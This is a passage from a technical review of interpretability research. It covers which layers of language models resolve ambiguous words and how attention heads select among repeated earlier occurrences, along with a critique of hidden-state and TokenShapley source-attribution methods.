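A large distance does not necessarily mean that a layer represents meaning well. The distance is largest in the middle layers, but several studies find that probes for meaning do best elsewhere. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (2024), Zhu Liu and colleagues probed Llama 2 layer by layer and found that the lower layers encoded word meaning best, while the higher layers were more involved in prediction.

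Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, a collection of texts in which each word is labeled with its dictionary sense. They used two 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths, matching the dip in their other tests, and partly recovered afterwards. The later layers did no better than the earlier ones. Rizwan and colleagues expected this because they think hidden states in higher layers increasingly represent the whole sequence and lose detail about the individual token.

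This probe's accuracy may depend more on word identity than on disambiguation. Its candidates are the senses of many different words, so recognising the word rules out nearly all of them. If one sense of that word is much more common than the others, a probe on a layer with no information about context could still get most examples right. That would explain why the curve resembles the one for token identity. Limiting the candidates to the senses of a single word would remove the advantage of recognising the word.

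The dip in probe accuracy and the peak in distance can both be real, just as token identity can be hard to decode but easy to match. Distance increases with any difference between two contexts, including grammar and topic, so two occurrences of "bank" could be furthest apart in the layers where their meaning is hard for a probe to decode.

The strongest evidence for early disambiguation comes from names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of the same person, place or organisation form a cluster that excludes everything else. They used about 160,000 sentences and five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their main score combines how much of a cluster belongs to the right entity with how many of that entity's mentions the cluster contains, both measured as shares.

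The scores peaked at a relative depth of about 0.2, as did the accuracy of a linear probe. Spelling might be enough to identify most names, but it can't easily explain the results for ambiguous names, which Sakata and colleagues also scored separately. In Llama-2 7B, the summary score for these names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8.

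Two features of the method probably help the early layers. Sakata and colleagues repeated each sentence in the input and measured the mention in the second copy, which could attend to everything in the first. With "Georgia borders Russia", for example, only the second "Georgia" can attend to "Russia". They also reduced each hidden state to 20 dimensions using linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate the labelled entities, so their distances ignore most of the vector. Phukan and colleagues use cosine similarity over the whole hidden state, which might not show the same separation at layer 8.

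They also tested whether a model could use the early states by inserting the hidden state of a mention into a prompt that asked Llama-2 13B which of two entities the mention referred to. Accuracy was about 74 per cent with states from early layers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and layer 4 of 40 was best. But the two entities could have different names, such as San Diego and San Francisco, so this test does not isolate ambiguity.

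### Nearby clues and distant ones

Which layers separate a word's meanings may depend on how far back the deciding words are. Attention measurements by Lad and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly use nearby tokens. If so, these layers could resolve "bank" in "The steep bank" but not a word whose clue is in an earlier paragraph.

An informal experiment tested this by truncating prompts. The experimenters took texts from a large training corpus and computed the hidden state of a token at every layer. They then cut the text before that token down to its last few tokens and ran the model again. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state from both results to reduce the effect of the narrow cone, then compared them by cosine similarity. A layer that used only nearby words should give nearly the same state both times.

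With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then mostly levelled off. When the experimenters kept only the token itself, the similarity was much lower, even after the first layer, so nearby words evidently make a large difference very early. The high early similarity is therefore not simply due to the token's own embedding dominating the states. Tokens more than ten back had especially little effect on ordinary content words and word fragments, but much more on punctuation.

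A critic pointed out that the curves for five and ten tokens of context fell at the same depths. If some layers specialised in closer words and others in more distant ones, the curves should separate. Most of the decline also happened in the early layers, which suggests that distant context arrives there too. The experimenters replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances and that they had never claimed a sharp boundary. Even with ten tokens, the similarity was usually well below 1, so early layers do take in some distant context.

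This makes a soft preference for nearby words likely, which would help reconcile the studies. Scott and colleagues used short sentences with the clue close to the word, and much of the distance in Llama appeared within the first quarter of the network. The repeated strings that did best in middle or later layers came from whole passages, where the clue could be much further away. But the experiment did not involve ambiguous words, so it can't show when a model resolves one.

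### When context arrives too late

A model can also resolve a word correctly and still answer wrongly. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that two processes run in parallel: the ambiguous word takes in the context that settles its meaning, and the tokens of a later question take in information from that word. If the second process finishes first, the question's tokens carry an unresolved meaning.

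The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, and several were repeated on Llama-2-13b. A typical prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and ends with the question of whether the bank is a geographical feature. In a second version, the question is whether it is a financial institution. The model scores only if it answers both versions correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia were added.

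Lepori and colleagues tested which meaning the word had at each layer by inserting its hidden state into a prompt and having Gemma explain it. For "bow" in the sense of a ribbon, the states from layers 0 and 6 produced a description of a weapon, and the state from layer 8 produced a decorative knot. For "spring" in the sense of a water source, layer 0 gave a software framework, layer 6 the season and layer 8 the right meaning. Layer 8 is at a relative depth of 0.19, close to where the scores for entities peaked. These examples were selected, but across the whole set of words, the unrelated sentences delayed the correct meaning to later layers.

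The delay matters because, about halfway through the network, the model stops using the context to process the question. When Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the clue five layers at a time, accuracy fell if those layers were in the first half of the network, but blocking had practically no effect in the second half. The logit lens showed the same limit, with right and wrong answers becoming distinguishable at around layer 20.

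They then took the ambiguous word's hidden state from the second half of the network and inserted it into the first half during another run on the same prompt. For ambiguous words, this raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points from a baseline of 50 per cent. The late states must often have contained a usable meaning that the model could not access when it processed the question. The gain was similar when they held the inserted state fixed through the intervening layers, so extra processing of that state was not the main cause.

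The reported gain is somewhat inflated because Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for every pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked. No single combination did as well, and inserting late states into the very earliest layers often made the results worse. A comparable search using small random changes to the hidden states helped very little, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

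This makes the claim about middle and later layers more precise. Later layers can hold a better resolved meaning at the ambiguous word, particularly when the clue is hard to find. But a token further on in the text can use that meaning only if it is resolved before the layer where that token stops taking in information from earlier tokens. The attribution method of Phukan and colleagues does not have this limit, because it compares hidden states from outside the model and can use any layer.

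### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would vary only the distance between an ambiguous word and the words that settle its meaning. It could place those words 2, 10 or 100 tokens earlier, with the same words immediately before the ambiguous word in every version. If early layers separate the meanings at 2 tokens but not at 100, much of the disagreement about which layers do this comes from the choice of sentences. Testing an unambiguous word in the same contexts would show how much of the difference between representations is unrelated to meaning.

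For each layer, the experimenters should report the cosine distance relative to unrelated words and the accuracy of a probe that chooses only between the meanings of one word. They should also patch the word's hidden state and measure the effect on the answer to a later question, since replacing the word's last state necessarily changes the prediction at the word itself. If the probe succeeds in early layers but the patch works only from the middle layers onwards, the early layers contain information about the meaning but don't yet determine it. If both succeed within the first fifth of the layers, even when the clue is far from the word, it would be hard to defend the claim that disambiguation happens in the middle and later layers.

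## How a model picks one of several earlier occurrences

A word's meaning can distinguish only some of its earlier occurrences. If a document mentions two people called David, the name has the same sense both times, but a model repeating what the document says about one of them still has to find the right mention. Most evidence about how models do this comes from attention heads, because a head can copy from one occurrence only if it attends to that occurrence more than to the others.

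### Mary and John in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example is a small one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to 26 attention heads, which work in three steps:

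1. At the second "John", some early heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. Both kinds record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", four heads in the eighth and ninth of the 12 layers attend mainly to the second "John". They pick up this record and use it to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, the *name movers*, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

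The name movers copy almost any name they attend to. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of them would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The answer therefore depends on where the name movers attend, which the heads in step 2 control. Patching those four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

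The model can make this choice between two names without distinguishing the two occurrences of "John". However, the signal from the early heads is mostly about position. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a signal for a different position, the preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they patched the steering heads themselves. Replacing it with a signal from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This matters for quotation because a signal about position, unlike one about the word, could distinguish two identical strings.

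The circuit is also less reliable when the prompt repeats the correct name. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary again raised the rate at which GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while mentioning John again caused almost no errors. The model evidently used repetition as a cue, which would help little when both candidates are the same word.

### One word with two continuations

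*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) gives each occurrence of a repeated string a different continuation, so the model's prediction shows which occurrence it used. In one prompt, the speaker mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and says they saw the Alamo. The prompt ends just after a third "San". A basic induction head would match both earlier occurrences of "San" and have no basis for favouring "Antonio".

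In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, an induction head in the third layer attended to "Antonio" and "Francisco" about equally, while one in the twentieth layer attended more to "Antonio". The same difference appeared on average over 32 prompts, including one about two cousins, David Chen and David Lee. The Alamo prompt is a weak test on its own because the model may have learned where the Alamo is during training.

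Most of the experiments therefore used random tokens arranged in blocks. Two blocks might be (b, c, a) and (c, b, a), so "c" comes before "a" in one and before "b" in the other. To predict the next token, the model has to work out which block it is in. All the models that Saanum and colleagues tested learned to do this from the prompt. They all had induction heads that favoured the continuation from the right kind of block, and these selective heads were in later layers than the unselective ones.

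They then tried to separate choosing an occurrence from copying. In the fourteenth layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they ablated a previous-token head and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right block. The ablated head had apparently supplied the context for that choice. This doesn't prove that it contributed nothing to the matching, because other previous-token heads may have been enough for the matching to continue.

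Ablating every head whose output revealed the current block also sharply reduced the model's prediction accuracy, far more than ablating the same number of other heads. But Saanum and colleagues ran all these ablations on random tokens, and measured only attention on ordinary sentences.

### The reader heads of Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Mark Oskin examined all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B on ordinary prose, using 2,048-token passages from four novels. Sixteen heads, which Oskin calls reader heads, were especially useful for predicting what the model would write next. When Oskin chose the heads separately on each half of the novels, the two lists shared 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32.

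To measure how well these heads choose, Oskin turned them into a simple rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token the heads attend to and predicts the word that followed it. Other versions choose the occurrence without using attention. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of positions where a basic text-based forecaster agreed with the model's top prediction. Where two figures appear, they are for the two halves of the novels.

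| How the rule chooses an earlier occurrence | Gain |
|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Longest matching suffix, or one of three similar text-only rules | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |

The longest-suffix rule picks the occurrence whose preceding tokens match the current ones for the longest stretch. It chose the same occurrence as the reader heads in 44 per cent of cases in one half and 51 per cent in the other. Recency and local wording therefore account for a good part, but far from all, of what the heads do.

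The reader heads use local wording when they can. All 13 shared heads attended more strongly to a continuation when two preceding tokens matched than when only one did. The head with the largest effect gave the continuation about 21 times its usual attention at that distance after a one-token match, and 176 times after a two-token match. A chain of previous-token heads, as in Qwen, could supply this kind of context.

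In about a tenth of all cases, the heads led to the right prediction and the suffix rule did not. In roughly four fifths of these, the occurrence the heads attended to shared no preceding token with the current position. It was usually not the latest occurrence either. For example, after "said the", the heads attended to the "the" in "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. When the model was continuing "to pay the", they attended to "to tell the coach" in the scene just before.

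Oskin observes that the chosen occurrence is typically from the same scene or about the same person or thing, and concludes that the heads choose by content. That seems likely, but we can't tell from the census which content they use. These cases would have little overlap in wording anyway, because they are the ones where the suffix rule failed, and Oskin did not measure how often the other candidates also lacked overlap. The model may also have already given "sergeant" some probability before layer 15, in which case the heads could have attended to a place where that word came next. Nobody ablated the heads, so it is unclear how much the predictions depend on them.

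Layers 15 to 22 lie around and just past the middle of the network, and Phukan and colleagues found that the middle layers of a Mistral-7B model worked best for attributing repeated strings. The similar depth is suggestive, but their measure compared whole hidden states, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

### Binding names to facts

Information about which things belong together is one kind of content that could guide the choice. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model has to connect each person with the right country. Researchers call this *binding*.

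Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models attach a tag to each pair. The hidden states of an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair $k$ are then roughly

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ depends on the word and $b$ on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

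They tested this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

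Such a tag could let a model tell identical strings apart, since two occurrences of "Paris" could have the same $f$ and different $b$. But all the names in this experiment were different, so it didn't test this. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the hidden states at every layer at once, so the result doesn't show in which layers the tags arise. They also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the words differently.

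Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, looked at individual layers and found that models combine several cues. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A second prompt rearranges the pairs so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patch the hidden state at the last position of the second prompt into the first. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

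| Cue in the patched state | Where it leads in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

All nine models, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, used a mixture. With 20 pairs, the positional cue dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could predict the model's preferences with a score for each pair $i$:

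$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the three cues point to. The positional cue is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two cues favours a single pair, with a weight that also varies with the place. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions was about 0.95 out of 1. Predictions based only on an exact position scored about 0.44, worse than treating all pairs as equally likely.

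In that model, which has 26 layers, the reflexive cue was present at the listed words in layers 6 to 12 and the other two cues in layers 12 to 19. At the last position, the cues built up in layers 16 to 18, and the answer appeared in layer 19. To check this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt never mentions. Patching layer 18 did not produce "cod", but patching layer 19 did. Evidently, the last position held a pointer to the answer at layer 18 and the answer itself at layer 19.

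Each list contained only distinct words. If the same answer occurred twice, a reflexive cue might lead to both occurrences, and the model would have to rely on the other cues. In the two-sentence document about Paris, "Lamar County" in the question could be a lexical cue. A positional cue would also work there, but probably not if Paris were mentioned twenty times.

### Pointing and fetching

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes such pointers in general terms. An early token holds an address alongside some content. A later token holds a matching pointer, and an attention head uses the match to copy the content to the later token. One head can therefore both select an occurrence and copy its content, even if other heads prepared the pointer.

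Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested these two functions separately. In their prompts, three boxes contain different objects, two boxes swap contents, and the model has to say what one box now contains. A second prompt had different objects and its answer in a different place. They took the attention weights of selected heads from the second prompt and inserted them into the first. If those heads only direct attention, the model should favour the object that the first prompt has in the second prompt's answer position, and the second prompt's own answer should become no more likely.

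One group of heads in Gemma 2 9B did this very clearly, raising the logit of the object at the new place by 6.79 and that of the second prompt's object by only 0.26. The heads that fetch the answer depend on this group for their queries, so they have to come later. Inserting attention weights into these later heads also raised the logit of the object at the new place, by 2.17, so they take some part in choosing the answer. The first group had a similar role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

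### When earlier tokens stop mattering

A model can pick one of several earlier occurrences only while it can still use information from earlier tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested up to which layer several 32-layer models can use that information. In one experiment, they froze the hidden states of all earlier tokens at some layer, so that every later layer could attend only to those same states. In another, they replaced the states with random vectors of the same length.

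When the question was about a country's capital, freezing did little harm after about layer 15, and random vectors did little harm after layers 20 to 25. Replacing the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" in the lower layers changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but doing so in the top third of the network had no effect.

However, the prompt never contains the word "Rome", so the model has to recall it. The SQuAD results are more relevant to quotation because each answer is a passage from a given paragraph. Llama2-7B performed normally if the freeze began at layer 20, and Yi-6B if it began at layer 25, but Mistral-7B did so only if its earlier tokens kept changing until about layer 30. Random vectors hurt performance more than freezing did. Llama2-7B tolerated them from layers 25 to 27, while the other two models never fully recovered.

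Copying from a paragraph thus seems to depend on earlier tokens into later layers than recalling a capital does. In Llama2-7B and Yi-6B, the states of those tokens must already contain whatever distinguishes the right source by the layer where freezing becomes harmless. Mistral-7B still depends on changes to those states well above Oskin's reader heads. Some of that dependence may be unrelated to the source, because the manipulation also affects the question and any part of the answer that the model has already written.

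The choice can also start before the token where copying happens. Oskin hid four seven-digit codes, all in the same format, in a 32,000-token document and asked Mistral-7B for the one that belonged to a certain word. The passage with the right code was visible to the model only from a chosen point in the question onward.

The model gave the right code in all eight trials when the passage was visible as it processed the identifying word. When the passage became visible only after that word, shortly before the answer, the model succeeded in just three or four. With the same delay but no rival codes, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 trials. Hiding the passage before the digits reduced success to zero, so the model needed the passage again later.

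This is quite direct evidence that the identifying word starts the selection and that the model returns to the source to copy. The numbers are small, but a second version of the test with rival codes gave an even clearer result. The model succeeded in 75 of 81 trials when the passage was visible from just before the identifying word, and in none when it was visible only afterwards. In that version, though, a passage visible only afterwards didn't help even without rivals, so competition can't be the only reason the identifying word matters.

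### Does the choice come before the copying?

The information that helps select an occurrence mostly appears before the copying step. The steering heads in GPT-2 Small come before the name movers, and in Gemma a pointer to the answer appears before the answer itself. The final selection still happens in the heads that copy, because their attention weights determine which occurrence they read. This order would also fit Qwen3-8B. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* found that, in that model, other tokens' attention to a name in layers 5 and 6 helped much later layers copy it exactly.

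However, some copying may happen before the model chooses an occurrence. The unselective induction head in the third layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B attends to both continuations of "San" and could make both more likely before later heads favour one. None of the experiments rules this out for ordinary text.

A decisive experiment would combine identical strings with the patching method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. Suppose one prompt says that David from sales drives a truck and David from legal drives a taxi, and ends with "The David from legal drives a". A second prompt says that David from sales drives a van and David from legal drives a tram, and ends with "The David from sales drives a". The experimenters would patch the hidden state at the final "a" from the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time.

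If the answer changes to "truck", the patched state encodes the choice of David, but the model has not yet copied a word. If it changes to "van", copying has already happened. If patching produced "truck" over a range of layers and "van" in later ones, that would show that the choice comes first. If "van" and "tram" both became more likely in the early layers and "tram" dropped out later, the model would be copying first and choosing afterwards. A direct change from "taxi" to "van" would suggest that choosing and copying happen in the same layer.

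Reversing the order of the two Davids in half of the second prompts would separate the effect of position from that of wording. The experimenters should then insert only the attention weights of the selective heads, as Oh and Demberg did, to test whether those heads determine which David the model picks. Only disabling the heads would be less reliable, because other heads can compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 Small, backup heads took over and the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent.

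## Whether the trade-off lies in the model or in the measurement

The claim that no single layer is best at both tasks comes from comparing whole hidden states by cosine similarity. An attention head instead multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them, so it can use one part of a hidden state and ignore the rest. The trade-off could therefore be a property of transformers or a by-product of the measure. A simple model shows how much of the trade-off the arithmetic of cosine similarity would produce on its own.

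### A hidden state with two parts

Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a part $w$ that depends on the word and a part $c$ that depends on the context:

$$h = \sqrt{\lambda}\,w + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,c$$

Both parts have length 1, and every $w$ is perpendicular to every $c$. The weight $\lambda$ is then the word's share of the squared length. It is 1 at layer 0 of a rotary model and falls as the layers add context. The cosine similarity of two hidden states is

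$$\cos(h_1,h_2) = \lambda\,(w_1\cdot w_2) + (1-\lambda)\,(c_1\cdot c_2)$$

Let the word parts of different words be perpendicular too, and let $\kappa_+$ be the cosine between two similar contexts and $\kappa_-$ the cosine between two dissimilar ones. This gives:

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same word, similar contexts | $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\kappa_+$ |
| Same word, dissimilar contexts | $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\kappa_-$ |
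| Different words, similar contexts | $(1-\lambda)\kappa_+$ |

Exact matching works if the second row is higher than the third, so that a word resembles itself in a new context more than it resembles its neighbours' replacements. Disambiguation works if the first row is higher than the second. The two margins are

$$E = \lambda - (1-\lambda)(\kappa_+ - \kappa_-), \qquad D = (1-\lambda)(\kappa_+ - \kappa_-)$$

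As $\lambda$ falls, $E$ shrinks and $D$ grows, so no layer can maximise both.

But a smaller margin doesn't have to cause errors. With $\kappa_+ = 0.7$ and $\kappa_- = 0.2$, both margins are positive for any $\lambda$ between one third and 1, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ they are 0.4 and 0.2. If hidden states contained nothing else, that layer would match every string and pick the right occurrence every time. Errors appear only when other differences between hidden states outweigh a margin, which is more likely with a small margin and more candidates. How severe the trade-off looks therefore depends on the data as well as the layer.

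The conflict also disappears when only part of each vector is compared. If a projection removes $w$, the remaining cosine is between the contexts, and the margin is the full 0.5 at any layer where $\lambda$ is below 1. The study of ambiguous names also compared only part of each vector, which may help explain why the two Georgias were distinguishable so early.

Real hidden states are more complicated than this model. Part of the vector depends on the combination of word and context, and $\lambda$ need not fall steadily, since the vectors for the two meanings of an ambiguous word move partly back together in late layers. The model also has no separate term for meaning, and that omission matters.

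### How the mix of spans decides the best layer

A benchmark usually reports one accuracy for all its spans, and that figure depends on how many of them are repeated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that layer 0 finds the source of 98 per cent of spans that occur once and 30 per cent of those that occur several times, while a middle layer gets 92 and 65 per cent.

| Share of repeated spans | Layer 0 | Middle layer |
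|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| 15% | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 78.5 |

If $g_u$ is layer 0's lead on unique spans and $g_r$ the middle layer's lead on repeated ones, the two layers draw level when the share of repeated spans is

$$p^* = \frac{g_u}{g_u + g_r} = \frac{6}{6 + 35} \approx 0.15$$

The model stays the same along each row of the table. A model that does best at layer 0 on QuoteSum might therefore do best at a different layer on contracts, where whole clauses recur.

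The unit of scoring also affects whether a repeated name is ambiguous. Ding and colleagues list passages as the candidates in QuoteSum and sentences as the candidates in Verifiability-Granular. A name that occurs twice in one passage causes no ambiguity in QuoteSum, but it could when the candidates are sentences. They also point out that models selected the target spans in both benchmarks, so users who highlight text themselves might ask about repeated strings at a different rate.

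### What averaging does to depth

The original method averages the hidden states of a span before comparing them. In the two-part model, this changes the balance between word and context. If a span has $n$ different words that share one context, the context part survives the averaging intact, while the word parts partly cancel. The word's share falls to

$$\lambda_n = \frac{\lambda/n}{\lambda/n + 1 - \lambda}$$

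With $\lambda = 0.9$, the token part's share drops to 69 per cent for a span of four tokens and 53 per cent for a span of eight. The average over a long span in an early layer could therefore behave like a single token several layers deeper. This does not apply to layer 0, which has no context part for averaging to preserve. The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest because the contexts of neighbouring tokens differ somewhat, but a curve measured on sentences could still peak at a different depth from one measured on names.

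Ding and colleagues replaced the average with a union. For each answer token, their method takes the two most similar prompt tokens. It pools these for the whole span, discards isolated ones, and predicts the passage with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity either as the cosine between hidden states from the middle layer or as the attention weight averaged over all the heads in the next layer.

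### Words the model has not seen yet

Their second change deals with the words that follow a span. In one example, the answer is that a company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively. At "one", a left-to-right model has no access to "2012", so its hidden state can't indicate which year's earnings to look for.

The method supplies the missing words by parsing the sentence's grammar. Starting from "one", it goes up the parse tree to the nearest verb, "earned", and collects the words that depend on that verb. It leaves out "two million dollars" and "2013", which belong to the other fact, and adds the evidence for the remaining words to the evidence for "one". The table shows the percentage of spans for which each combination found the right source.

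| Method | QuoteSum, Qwen2 | QuoteSum, Llama2 | Verifiability-Granular, Qwen2 | Verifiability-Granular, Llama2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, average | 80.4 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| Hidden states, average, parsing | 79.3 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Hidden states, union | 80.0 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 65.3 |
| Hidden states, union, parsing | 89.4 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Attention, union | 79.4 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
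| Attention, union, parsing | 93.3 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 78.2 |

The union alone usually makes little difference. Parsing helps a great deal, but only when combined with the union, because averaging the extra words into one vector blurs it. Qwen2's score on QuoteSum rose by nine points with the same hidden states, so much of the middle layer's apparent weakness came from the query.

It is less clear that the method became better at disambiguation. The extra words also provide more strings to match, and Ding and colleagues did not score repeated strings separately. On QuoteSum, using the whole sentence as the span worked almost as well with attention weights, at 92.5 per cent for Qwen2 and 93.2 for Llama2. When they used Qwen2's attention instead of a parser to select the related words, the score was 86.0, a gain about half as large as with the parser.

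A more accurate method also doesn't always find text the model relied on. Deleting the passages chosen by plain attention lowered the log probability of Qwen2's QuoteSum spans by 4.08. Deleting those chosen by averaged hidden states lowered it by 5.85, although the two methods were about equally accurate on the benchmark. With parsing, the drop for attention rose to 6.17.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more evidence about what the middle layer contains. Ding and colleagues translated the answers into Chinese and left the documents in English, which removed most of the shared strings. Using averaged hidden states from the middle layer of Qwen2, they still found the right passage for 76.1 per cent of QuoteSum spans, compared with 80.4 per cent in English. On Verifiability-Granular, accuracy fell from 67.1 to 61.6 per cent.

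Numbers and untranslated names may account for some of this, but the middle layer clearly doesn't need identical words to find a source. The two-part model would have to count this shared meaning as context, even though it belongs to the words. Part of a deeper layer's advantage on repeated strings could also come from the meaning of the surrounding words, without any record of a particular place in the document.

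### The cone and the tuned threshold

Anisotropy is easy to add to the model. If every hidden state also contains the same fixed vector, which makes up a share $m$ of its squared length, each cosine becomes

$$\cos' = m + (1-m)\cos$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and the context values used above, the same word in dissimilar contexts has a cosine of 0.68, and different words in similar contexts have 0.28. If $m$ is 0.9, these values become 0.968 and 0.928. Their order stays the same, but both now exceed a threshold of 0.5, which would separate them without the fixed vector.

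Phukan and colleagues avoided this by tuning the threshold for each layer, but each layer's score then depends on the share of copied tokens in the tuning data. If nearly every token is copied, a low threshold that accepts everything can give a high F1 score at any layer, which is roughly what happened on Verifiability-Granular. The curves for finding copied tokens may therefore understate the real differences between layers.

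The cone alone doesn't change how passages rank within a layer, but it shrinks the margins, from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.02 in the example. Other differences between hidden states could then more easily change the ranking.

### Matching the string and comparing the prefix

If the trade-off arises because a single cosine similarity is used both to match exact words and to tell similar occurrences apart, a method could handle the two tasks separately, as Xiao and colleagues' TokenShapley does. For every document token, it stores the token itself and a vector for the text before it (the prefix). To attribute a word in the answer, it looks for stored prefixes close to the question and the answer so far, then checks whether the token that follows is exactly the same word. The string comparison matches words without error, so the vector has to represent only context.

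In the document about the two towns called Paris, the stored prefixes could be "The Louvre stands in" and "The seat of Lamar County, Texas, is". The question mentions Lamar County, so the second prefix should be closer.

The method then distributes credit among the document tokens using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the closest prefix in a set $S$ of document tokens precedes the right word, and 0 otherwise. The credit for token $z$ is its average effect on $v$ over all sets of the other tokens:

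$$\phi_z = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\,z} \frac{|S|!\,(N-1-|S|)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S+z)-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of document tokens, and $S+z$ is the set $S$ with $z$ added. This definition does not always distinguish between occurrences of a repeated word. Suppose there are only three stored tokens. The Texan "Paris" has the closest prefix, some other word has the next closest, and the French "Paris" has the most distant. Their credits are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, so the right occurrence gets the most credit. But if both occurrences of "Paris" are closer than any other word, they get equal credit, because either one alone would produce the right prediction. The choice between them then depends on the other tokens in the span. Xiao and colleagues used this version, with a single nearest neighbour, in all their experiments.

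The paper doesn't state which layer supplies the prefix vectors, so its results can't support any claim about layer depth. It refers to an "embedding model" in one place and to the language model's hidden state in another. Its memory estimate assumes vectors of 768 numbers, but the three language models it tests all use 4,096. The table gives accuracy in per cent alongside the paper's rerun of the original hidden-state method.

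| Dataset and model | Original hidden-state score | Rerun | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, Mistral | 89.95 | 80.73 | 92.20 |
| QuoteSum, Yi | 89.24 | 75.59 | 91.27 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Mistral | 77.71 | 71.28 | 84.77 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Yi | 77.61 | 61.54 | 84.77 |

TokenShapley's claimed improvement of 11 to 23 points is relative to the rerun. Over the original scores, it gains about 2 points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular.

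The reason the rerun scored so much lower is relevant to the trade-off. Phukan and colleagues selected the best layer for each model on training data, while Xiao and colleagues always used the middle one. Xiao and colleagues also had to guess the number of anchor tokens and the window length, but changing these moved their scores on Verifiability-Granular by only about two points, so they probably don't explain gaps of 6 to 16 points. The choice of layer could explain the gaps if most spans are unique and the middle layer is worse at exact matching. Xiao and colleagues also used instruction-tuned versions of the models, which may account for part of the difference.

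TokenShapley also found every value in the list of random key–value pairs, while the rerun missed some. This is good evidence that the rerun's errors on this list came from comparing averaged vectors, not from missing information in the prompt.

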